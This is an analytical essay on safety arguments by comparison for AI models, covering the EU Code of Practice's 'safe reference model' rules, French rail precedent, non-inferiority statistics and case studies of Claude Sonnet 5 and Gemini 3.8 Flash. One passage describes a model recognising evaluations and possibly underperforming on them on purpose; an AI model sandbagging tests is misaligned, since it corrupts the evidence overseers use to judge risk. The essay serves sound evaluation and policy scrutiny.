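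A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when incidents are discovered late. If incidents take six months to come to light, a clean record after a year of use covers only the first six months, and the limit on the incident rate rises from 3 a year to 6. If people also eventually trace only half of all incidents to the model, the limit rises to 12. In general, the limit is 3/(d(t − L)), where t is the number of years the model has been in use, L is the delay in years, and d is the share of incidents that people eventually trace to the model.

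### Findings that depend on safeguards

A finding that a model is safe because of its safeguards does not extend to a new model with weaker ones, even if the two are equally capable. Suppose that 100 attempts a year to misuse a model would succeed without safeguards, and that filters and account checks stop 99 of them. The developer judges one successful attempt a year acceptable. It then releases a second model with the same capabilities but with filters that stop only 90 of the 100. The developer can truthfully report that the second model is no more capable than the first, although it poses ten times the risk.

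A developer can reuse the old model's account checks and filter with a new model, though it should still test whether the new model's answers get past the filter. Refusals are harder to carry over, because the developer has to train them into the new model and test them again. If the developer publishes the new model's parameters, it gives up most of these protections. The Code requires developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against people who try to get round them, and to test more thoroughly the more the finding depends on those safeguards.

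A reviewer can't tell from the words "acceptable risk" whether a finding rests on inability or on safeguards, but can find out from the Model Report, which the developer sends to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The Code requires this report to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The finding rests on inability if the second risk is acceptable, and on the safeguards if only the first is.

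*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a case in which the transfer is convincing. A developer trains a large, a medium and a small model at the same time (the talk uses Anthropic's names, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), shows that the large one is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the medium one. The reference model has then been assessed recently, the developer knows both models well, and the comparison includes the safeguards.

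### Whether an old finding still holds

An assessment applies to a model with particular tools and users. The developer may later let the model browse the web, run programs or use more computing time on each answer. People can then do more with it, even if its parameters haven't changed.

The phrase "no more capable than the reference model" is ambiguous because better tools can make a model more capable after it has been assessed. Suppose the reference model could complete 10% of a set of dangerous tasks when the developer assessed it. With the tools available two years later, it completes 25%, and so does the new model. The developer can truthfully say that the new model is no more capable than the reference model. But the developer found the risk acceptable at 10%, and nobody has found it acceptable at 25%. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the new model with the reference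 model as originally assessed, or by assessing the reference model again with current tools.

The Code requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its conclusion. Its examples include:

- changes in what the model can do, such as through further training, extra tools or more computing time
- changes in how people use it
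- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one
- better methods of testing

If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months, but only for models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. A model that the developer has since surpassed no longer needs these regular updates, even though it may be the reference for several newer models. New reasons to doubt the old safety finding could therefore go unnoticed.

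### "Safe reference models" in the EU Code

The Code turns the predecessor argument into a formal procedure. Appendix 2.1 defines a "safe reference model", and Appendix 2.2 sets the tests that a new model must pass to count as "similarly safe or safer". Both terms apply to one risk at a time, so a model can be a safe reference model for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of manipulation.

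A reference model counts as safe if it meets three conditions. The first is met if the developer completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. It is also met if the model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published, which the European Commission says was on 10 July 2025. A model released on 9 July 2025 therefore meets the first condition even if nobody had fully assessed it and hardly anyone had used it.

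Some very capable models meet the first condition only because of their release date. In a statement on the day of publication, the chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Any finding that Opus 4 was safe depends partly on the stronger protections that Anthropic applied as a precaution, which the first condition does not take into account.

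The provision was probably a transitional measure, since no model could have completed the Code's assessment when the Code appeared. It should matter less over time, because a developer can use it only for a new model that is no more capable than those of mid-2025, but it has no expiry date. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025) reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Between those dates, a developer can argue that a model already subject to enforcement is safe by comparing it with one that isn't.

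The second condition is that the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer has this for its own models, and for any other model if it has all the information, including the parameters, that it would need to carry out the full assessment itself. This rules out almost any competitor's closed model. Open-weight models are harder to judge, because their parameters are public but much of the other information may not be. A developer that is uncertain about the reference model must use a wider safety margin.

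The condition guards against comparisons with models that the developer can't examine, but it does less to ensure that the developer has examined the reference model. A company may have had an old model's parameters for years without ever testing whether the model helps with biological weapons, and under the Code it would still be presumed to have sufficient visibility.

The third condition is that the developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. This is the main limit on the rule about dates. If an old model has been involved in a serious incident, or has done alarmingly well in newer tests, the developer may no longer be able to use it as a reference. But the condition requires only an absence of evidence that the model is unsafe, so a model that few people have studied will often meet it.

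An older model can therefore become a safe reference model without any positive evidence that it is safe. Its release date satisfies the first condition, its developer's ownership satisfies the second, and a lack of known problems satisfies the third. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call acceptance by convention. The AI Office has some ways to check. A developer that relies on a comparison must explain in its Model Report how both models meet the criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can take enforcement actions such as requesting information, seeking access to a model or recalling one.

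### What the status is worth, and how a developer can lose it

A new model that counts as similarly safe or safer is exempt from several duties. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, its developer does not have to:

- arrange for independent outside experts to evaluate it
- give such experts free access to it after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards
- update its Model Report every six months, provided that the model has this status for every risk the developer has identified
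- publish a summary of the Model Report

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, send the Model Report to the AI Office, maintain suitable safeguards and report serious incidents. The Code's drafters wanted to spare developers from repeating assessments that are still appropriate, which is sensible for a smaller model in a family whose largest model has just been fully assessed.

But all of the exemptions except the one from six-monthly updates reduce what people outside the company can discover, which makes the third condition for safe reference models less reliable. Outside experts are less likely to find grounds for concern about a model they have never examined. Its developer could later cite the absence of such grounds to use the model as a reference for the next one. That argument would be circular, since experts would have found no grounds for concern partly because the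 developer had already treated the model as safe.

This can happen only if a model that used the exemptions can itself become a safe reference model, and the Code is unclear on whether it can. A model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment to qualify. Elsewhere the Code refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which suggests that a model that used the exemptions has not completed it. On this reading, the reference model must always be one that was fully assessed or one from before the Code, so chains can't form. But a developer could reply that it completed everything the Code required of it. The Signatory Taskforce would be the natural place to settle this, since the signatories set it up, with the AI Office as chair, to help apply the Code consistently.

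METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might write the exemptions into its own policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted it for a hypothetical developer. In the draft, the developer reassesses its most capable models every six months and gives outside evaluators access to its models, but it exempts similarly safe or safer models from both. METR says it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend these provisions if regulation did not require them.

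A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks were never acceptable. The developer then has six months either to find another safe reference model or to fulfil all the duties that the newer model was exempt from. If the developer has compared ten models with the same reference, it has to do this for all ten at once.

The Code's other duties continue during the six months, which is a long time to leave a doubtful model on the market. One reason a developer may have to update a Model Report is a serious incident involving a similar model, and the Code's definition of "similar model" explicitly includes safe reference models. An incident with the reference model can therefore require the developer to reconsider the newer model within a reasonable time. If the developer concludes that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, it must restrict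 or withdraw the model as necessary. The six-month rule seems to apply only to the exemptions, so it should not delay that decision.

The Code's exemption from security measures is based on the availability argument instead. A developer does not have to protect a model's parameters from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, and that open-weight model need not meet any of the conditions for a safe reference model.

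### How rail regulators treat a reference system

Rail regulators have long accepted safety arguments by comparison, under stricter conditions than the Code's. The French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, STRMTG, explains in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) how the French version works for metros and trams. GAME means "globally at least equivalent" and is closely related to the GAMAB principle that Williams and colleagues cite. The comparison can be with the existing system or with others that provide a comparable service.

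STRMTG requires a reference system to have been in operation for at least two years with a favourable record, meaning that no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. Two accident-free years alone would prove little, since they are consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 accidents a year. Near-accidents make the record more informative. If a typical system has 100 near-accidents for every accident, two years without any near-accident are consistent with a rate of at most one accident in about 67 years. AI developers could use near misses in the same way, and the Code calls for them to take near misses into account. But they would need to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate that ratio.

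Even when a reference system has a favourable record, standards may have improved since engineers designed it. If so, the project team has to identify every difference between current good practice and the practice behind the reference system, and then correct or justify each one. EU rail law similarly requires that a reference system still qualify for approval today. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to retest the reference model with current methods before relying on it. The Code, however, allows a model from before July 2025 to qualify without such a test.

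STRMTG also states that matching an unsafe system can't justify putting a new one into service. Matching a system already in operation isn't always enough for authorisation either. The state's inspectors have to accept the reference system, and the project team has to supply evidence that it is safe and a list of the differences between the two systems. According to ERA, the EU's railway agency, EU rules also provide for a separate assessment body to check how the applicant assessed the risks and what it concluded. Under the Code, by contrast, a developer decides for itself whether its reference model qualifies and explains its decision to the AI Office.

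The French principle limits what a project may count in its own favour. It can't offset a higher risk of derailment or fire with a lower risk of hitting individual pedestrians. It also can't take credit for passengers who switch to it from the roads, because STRMTG believes this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. An AI developer would be taking similar credit if it counted people who switched to its model from a more dangerous competitor.

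Rail systems are easier to compare than AI models. STRMTG insists that metros be compared with metros and trams with trams, under similar operating conditions, whereas people use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer never planned. STRMTG accepts that even trams sometimes lack a comparable system for how they fit into a city's streets, because traffic, speeds and road users differ from place to place. It nevertheless extends the principle to automated road vehicles in *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025).

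STRMTG also expects the project team to follow recognised standards where they exist, and allows a comparison with an existing system only where they don't. If a design is so new that no reference system exists, the team has to analyse the risks directly.

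## Testing whether the new model is no more capable

In both the predecessor argument and the availability argument, the developer claims that the new model is no more capable than the reference model. Developers usually support this claim by showing that the new model scores lower on tests than the reference model, or about the same. The strength of this evidence depends on what the tests measured, how many tasks they contained, and how hard the developer tried to get good results from each model.

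A careful comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose capabilities that someone would need in order to cause the harm in question.
2. Set the margin before testing. The margin is the largest increase in capability that the comparison will still count as no increase.
3. Put equal effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, for both models.
4. Run both models on the same tasks.
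5. Report, for each capability, the largest increase that the results leave open.

For a biological weapon, the relevant tasks might include planning how to obtain a virus, designing DNA fragments and working out why a laboratory procedure failed. General tests of reasoning or coding are also worth running, because they can reveal improvements nobody thought to look for. But METR cautions in its example framework that benchmark scores don't map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. This makes the margin hard to set.

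### Setting the margin

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice using the reference model has a 40% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%. If the new model raises the chance at each step to 45%, the chance of completing the attack becomes 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%. A margin of only 5 percentage points at each step would therefore allow the chance of a successful attack to rise by about 80%.

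If four of the steps were easy and only one was hard, the same 5 points would matter much less, because going from 40% to 45% on the hard step would raise the chance of success by only an eighth. A developer therefore can't defend a margin without explaining how the tested skills combine into an attack. Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often omit the margin.

The developer also has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, if the results can't rule out an increase of 11 points, it can probably find reasons why 12 would be harmless.

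### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the developer sets a margin of 5 points and tests each model on 200 independent tasks. The reference model solves 40% of them and the new model 43%. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two models are equally capable, and asks how surprising the results would be if that were true. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

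√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.43 × 0.57/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

If the models were equally capable, the new one would score at least 3 points higher about 27% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, and the developer might report that the new model is no more capable.

But the results are also compatible with a much larger increase. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the largest increase reasonably consistent with the data, is 3 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 11 points, which is more than twice the developer's margin.

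A smaller test would make the problem worse. If the percentages were the same on only 100 tasks, the difference would be even less significant, but the upper bound would rise to more than 14 points. A developer that relies on significance tests therefore benefits from testing less, because small tests rarely show a significant increase in capability.

Medical researchers have a method that avoids this, called a non-inferiority test. They use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. They start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to be strong enough to reject that assumption. In a comparison of AI models, the "worse" result is greater capability to cause harm. If p_ref and p_new are the models' true success rates and δ is the margin, the test compares two hypotheses:

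- the starting assumption, p_new − p_ref ≥ δ
- the claim that the developer wants to establish, p_new − p_ref < δ

The developer can make its claim only if the upper bound is below δ. In the example the bound is 11 points and δ is 5, so the new model fails the test. This means the developer hasn't ruled out an increase it had decided was too large, though the new model may still be no more capable than the reference model. The developer can run more tasks, or assess the new model directly instead.

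A model can also pass the test while being clearly more capable. If the reference model solves 40% of 10,000 tasks and the new model solves 42%, the one-sided 95% bounds on the increase are about 0.9 and 3.1 points. The new model is almost certainly better, but by less than the margin. The developer should report this increase as well as the test result, particularly because permitted increases can add up over successive releases.

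### How many tasks a comparison needs

To rule out a 5-point increase, a developer needs many more than 200 tasks. Suppose the two models are in fact equally capable, each solving 40% of the tasks, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. The number of tasks per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60/0.05² ≈ 1,190.

The value 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of tasks. The number also depends on how capable the new model really is:

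| True capability of the new model | Tasks per model, for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 5 points below the reference | 290 |
| equal to the reference | 1,190 |
| 2 points above the reference | 3,300 |

It is therefore much easier to show that a small model is no more capable than a large sibling than to show that a model is no more capable than its near-equal predecessor.

Testing several capabilities further raises the number of tasks needed. If a developer tests five capabilities and has an independent 80% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To bring that overall chance back to 80%, the developer needs about 2,160 tasks for each capability.

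Specialised tests of dangerous capabilities can be very small. Anthropic uses one that tests whether a model can design DNA that evades the screening of synthesis orders, and it covers ten pathogens. A test this small can still reveal an alarming new ability, but it can't show that two models are within a few points of each other.

Running both models on the same tasks can reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the variation caused by easy and hard tasks. In the 200-task example, suppose that both models solve 70 of the tasks, only the new model solves another 16, and only the reference model solves another 10. The scores are still 43% and 40%. Let b be the share of tasks that only the new model solves (8%) and c the share that only the reference model solves (5%). The standard error is then

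√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points,

and the upper bound falls from 11 points to about 7.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed most when the two models' results rarely differ. To rule out a 5-point increase when the models are equally capable, the developer needs about 500 tasks if their results differ on 20% of them, and about 250 if they differ on 10%. If the models succeed and fail independently, their results will differ on 48% of the tasks and pairing won't reduce the number needed. Models from the same family probably fail many of the same tasks, so pairing should help most with comparisons inside one company. It also gives reviewers a list of the tasks that only the new model can solve, which may be more informative than the difference between the scores.

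All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks consist of 40 tasks, each in five slightly different versions, and each model always gets the same result on all five, the developer has only 40 independent results. The upper bound in the first, unpaired example would then be about 21 points instead of 11. Similarly, repeated attempts at one task show how reliably a model can do that task, but not how it would do on others.

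### Eliciting both models equally

A model's score also depends on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give it, and these can matter more than which model they test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context.

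If someone tested an exact copy of Astra with the standard harness and compared the result with the higher score, they would conclude that the copy was 37 points less capable than the original. Using the standard harness for both avoids this mistake, and the foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. But identical conditions may not be enough for a safety comparison. People who misuse a model will look for the harness that suits it best, so a standard harness could understate what a new model adds. A developer should ideally compare the two models both under the same conditions and with the best setup it can find for each.

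METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. A developer using Sol as its reference could make its own model look weaker by citing the longest of the three. To avoid this, the developer would have to calculate both models' horizons in the same way.

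Under-eliciting the new model is the more dangerous mistake, because it hides an increase in capability. Under-eliciting the reference model is more cautious, because it exaggerates the increase, but it also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a real one. Suppose the reference model scored 30% two years ago with the tools of the time, and the new model scores 42% with today's. The developer may attribute all 12 points to better tools, but it can't know this without retesting the reference model with today's tools. If the reference model now scores 41%, better tools explain 11 of the 12 points, but this doesn't show that the original finding that the reference model was safe still holds.

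Even leading developers have missed basic methods. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) records that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic said at the time that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team said in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across.

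That is a reasonable defence when a developer compares a model with a distant threshold. It doesn't work for two models of similar ability, because the error can be larger than the gap between them. If better prompting would have added 6 points to the new model's score and 1 point to the reference model's, a comparison with a 5-point margin could easily give the wrong result.

Later improvements can also help some models more than others. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper relative of its Opus models that it released in June 2026, included a biological design task. Each model received measurements of RNA sequences, without being told what they measured, and had to predict the results for other sequences and design better ones. In the basic version, with two hours of tool use, Sonnet 5 predicted results slightly better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but worse than every other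 model in the comparison. Anthropic then gave the models 24 hours of tool use, twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and eight reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure and performed about as well overall as Opus 4.8.

A comparison based only on the basic version would have missed this. Developers can guard against the problem by testing both models at several levels of help and checking whether the new model gains more as the help increases. Some uncertainty remains because they can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

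A model might also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. But if a new model recognised tests more often than the reference model and deliberately did worse on them, the comparison would be unfair even if testers put equal effort into both models.

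### Equal scores that hide a difference

If both models solve nearly every task, the test can't show which would do better on harder tasks. A non-inferiority test doesn't detect this problem. When the reference model scores 97%, no model can beat it by 5 points, so every new model passes a test with a 5-point margin.

Anthropic's recent frontier models pass the highest threshold, equivalent to as much as 40 hours of human work, on all but one of the company's tests of AI research skills. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic therefore reported the tasks that have no maximum score, plus the one remaining task that still separates recent models. This is a sensible way to keep these ageing tests useful for comparison, even though Anthropic no longer relies on them to decide whether a model has crossed the danger threshold.

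Average scores can hide a difference even when the tests are hard enough. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on each of five skills, while the new model scores 35% on four of them and 60% on the fifth. Both average 40%. If attackers used to fail because they lacked the fifth skill, the new model is considerably more dangerous.

Real models improve unevenly in this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on a range of tests. The score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 52 to 56. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general ability to act as an agent, the score nearly tripled, from 5.4% to 14.9%, and on one test of reading charts it fell slightly. A developer that looked only at the index would have seen an increase of less than a tenth, though Google did not rely on it and gave the new model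 its own safety assessment.

Two models can have equal scores but different costs. Suppose each has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the user can recognise a correct solution. If an attempt costs $10, a user with $100 gets ten attempts and a 65% chance of success. If it costs $5, the same user gets twenty attempts and an 88% chance. To detect this difference, a developer has to compare the models on the same budget of money or time, as well as on the same number of attempts.

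Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 roughly as capable as Mythos, and concluded that it did not cross the danger thresholds that Mythos had not crossed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, found this reasonable only if Anthropic had confirmed that half the price and a somewhat higher speed did not change the result.

### The test in the EU Code of Practice

Appendix 2.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what a developer must show before it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer has to meet three conditions for each risk:

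- After identifying the risks, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- It knows of no differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

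The word "all" in the benchmark condition is valuable because it stops a developer from offsetting a gain in one dangerous skill with losses in others. The Code relaxes the condition by allowing developers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but it gives no figure for how large these increases can be.

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" could mean at least two things. A developer might take it to mean that a new model passes if its score is within the measurement error of the reference model's. The model that scored 43% on 200 tasks would then pass, and even stronger models would pass a smaller test with a larger error. The phrase could also mean that the error itself has to be negligible, which would require thousands of tasks.

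Other parts of the Code support the stricter reading. Appendix 2.2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error. The Code also lists using large samples and measuring statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A developer could satisfy these provisions by publishing the upper bound on the increase in capability and showing that it is below a margin set in advance, but the appendix does not specifically require a non-inferiority test.

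The Code requires developers to run these "light-weight" benchmarks, a term that suggests quick, automated tests, under its general rules for evaluations. Those rules call for elicitation at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model, with methods such as fine-tuning and extra computing time, and for tools that match the model's expected use. This could take up much of the time that the benchmarks are supposed to save, but without it low scores would be poor evidence of low capability.

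The Code's glossary defines "model" in most of the Code as all the relevant versions of a model, such as those with different tools or safeguards, but in comparisons as a single version. Showing that a version without web access is no more capable than the reference model therefore doesn't show the same for a version that can browse the web.

The benchmark condition requires positive evidence. The other two depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so a developer that investigates less may find them easier to meet. In its example framework, METR makes the last condition somewhat stricter by adding differences in architecture and deployment.

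METR's example framework also uses comparisons to identify models that may be dangerous. Several companies had treated models such as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent as possibly dangerous in biology, as a precaution. Under the framework, any model with similar results on biological tests goes in the same risk category unless later evidence shows otherwise. Uncertainty about which of two similar models is more capable therefore leads to more protection, but it can lead to less when a developer uses the comparison to argue for release.

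### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Anthropic once decided when a comparison was enough by using a numerical rule, the "notably more capable" standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4.1. The thresholds were a fourfold gain in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required no further testing for a model below the standard, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

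The fourfold figure served as a margin, but it was measured in computing power rather than harm, and it was the same whichever skills had improved. Anthropic's first policy had mentioned a similar figure, a sixfold "scaling buffer", and in 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

Anthropic chose the six-month interval partly for convenience. The interval was originally three months, but after finishing one set of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended it to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The policy counted calendar time because the company had no metric for how much fine-tuning and better elicitation had improved a model. A fixed interval at least limits how long improvements can go unexamined, provided someone checks. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion objected that Anthropic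 had promised to make the preliminary check only "routinely", and would have preferred a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment every six months. The Anthropic employee disputed the criticism.

Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the current version, it instead publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and analyses a new model between reports if the model meets the "significantly more capable" condition. For a model used only internally, the condition concerns risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed.

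The new policy gives no number for "significantly". This lets Anthropic respond to a sharp gain in one dangerous skill that a measure of overall computing power might miss. It also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company should have published an analysis and didn't. The regular Risk Reports partly make up for this, because they do not depend on anyone deciding that a new model is much more capable.

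### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic applied the new policy to Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, using different reference models for different risks. It compared Sonnet 5 with Claude Mythos 5 on automating AI research and with Opus 4.8 on novel chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, it found Sonnet 5 less capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and gave it safeguards similar to theirs.

The company reran many automated tests, including five on biology, several on AI research and four on cyberattacks. It ran the biology tests on several versions of the model from different stages of training and on one without safeguards against harmful requests. It then reported the highest score any version achieved on each of these tests, which is a cautious way to estimate a model's limits.

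For Sonnet 5, Anthropic did not repeat its expert red-teaming for chemical and biological weapons, its trials of how much a model helps human participants, or its staff survey about AI research. It said it used only automated chemical and biological evaluations because the model did not advance the frontier of capability. It then used the automated results as evidence for that same conclusion. Automated tests can show that more expensive ones are unnecessary, so this reasoning isn't necessarily circular, but it works only if the automated tests would have detected the kind of improvement that the more expensive ones look for.

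The results for AI research support Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5 well:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 372× | 431× | 285× |
| Speeding up model training | 50.7× | 69.6× | 26.5× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 24.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 70.4% | 85.3% | 76.1% |

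Sonnet 5 scores below Mythos 5 in every row, mostly by a wide margin. It beats Opus 4.7 on the compiler task, so Anthropic would have had to qualify a claim that it was no more capable than Opus 4.7. Anthropic avoided this problem by using Mythos 5 as its reference.

The comparison for novel weapons is weaker. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about that model, which it had assessed partly by comparison with Mythos Preview. But Sonnet 5 generally outperformed both Opus models on one of the two tests most relevant to this risk, in which a model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, will assemble correctly. Anthropic describes this test as an early indicator that can't establish a dangerous capability by itself, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is more dangerous. However, "comparable" is a less demanding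 standard than "no more capable", and Anthropic did not say how large a difference it would have accepted.

Ensuring equal elicitation was also a minor problem. On a task about acquiring a virus, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Outside databases had limited how often Sonnet 5 could consult them, which made three subtasks impossible. Anthropic did not treat the lower score as evidence that dangerous capability had declined. It assumed that Sonnet 5 could give significant help with known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards.

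### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google used a shorter version of the argument three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that, compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas covered by the company's safety framework. Google had assessed 3.7 Flash a month earlier and found that it reached none of the framework's danger thresholds, so it said it was confident that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach them either.

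For ordinary content safety, Google reran automated tests and had specialist teams try to provoke harmful answers. It published how the results changed from 3.7 Flash, including that safety in languages other than English worsened by 5.4 percentage points. Its reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. For the most severe risks, Google's model card (a shorter equivalent of a system card) mentions "assessments" but gives no scores, list of tests or margin. Readers can't tell whether Google found a small increase in capability and judged it immaterial, or used tests too small to detect one.

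This matters because 3.7 Flash was not far from some of the thresholds. Google DeepMind reported that it had reached the alert threshold, an earlier warning level, for both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google judged the model to be below the danger threshold because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. A new model that needed even slightly less steering could weaken that reasoning.

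The crucial evidence about 3.7 Flash came from human experts, and automated benchmarks might have missed it. Google's card for 3.8 Flash does not report whether experts repeated those weapons tests. It does report that the model is better at software engineering, which could plausibly help with cyberattacks, and at long office tasks. To treat 3.8 Flash as similarly safe under the EU Code, Google would have to show that any resulting increases on the relevant benchmarks were minor and did not materially raise the risk.

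Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Google relied on its results for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model, was "less capable". If a smaller model is much weaker than a larger model in the same family on every relevant skill, a few hundred tasks can be enough to show this. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an improved version of its reference model, so Google would need a much larger test to show that the improvements did not extend to dangerous skills.

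## How open-weight developers argue from models already available

The developer of an open-weight model can't filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model later, because people run it on their own machines. The developer can defend a release in two main ways, by showing that the model is incapable of serious harm even after attackers have modified it, or by showing that attackers can already do as much harm with other tools. OpenAI used both arguments in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, and it published a study of the tests behind both arguments. By then, researchers already had a fairly standard way to compare a model with existing tools.

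### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to find out how much open models add to the misuse that closed models and older technology already allow. Most of the 25 authors were academics, though a few worked at organisations that release open models, such as Meta. The framework has six steps, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse:

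1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, in view of those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, with new defences or better versions of old ones.
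6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model may write scam emails well, for example, but it adds little risk if the filters that catch scam emails written by people also catch the model's.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found all of them incomplete except Thiel and colleagues' study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The studies of scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that moderators keep trying to remove. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing. Gopal and colleagues examined whether a model could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus, but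 did not compare its help with what is already on the internet or discuss controls on buying the materials.

As Kapoor and colleagues point out, an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But by itself it doesn't show whether open models add risk, so how missing evidence counts depends on who has the burden of proof. It favours release if a government has to justify restricting open models, and counts against release if a developer has to justify releasing one, as Buhl and colleagues recommend for safety cases. A developer that wants to rely on the framework therefore has to complete the six steps for its own model, and can't just point to the gaps in other people's work.

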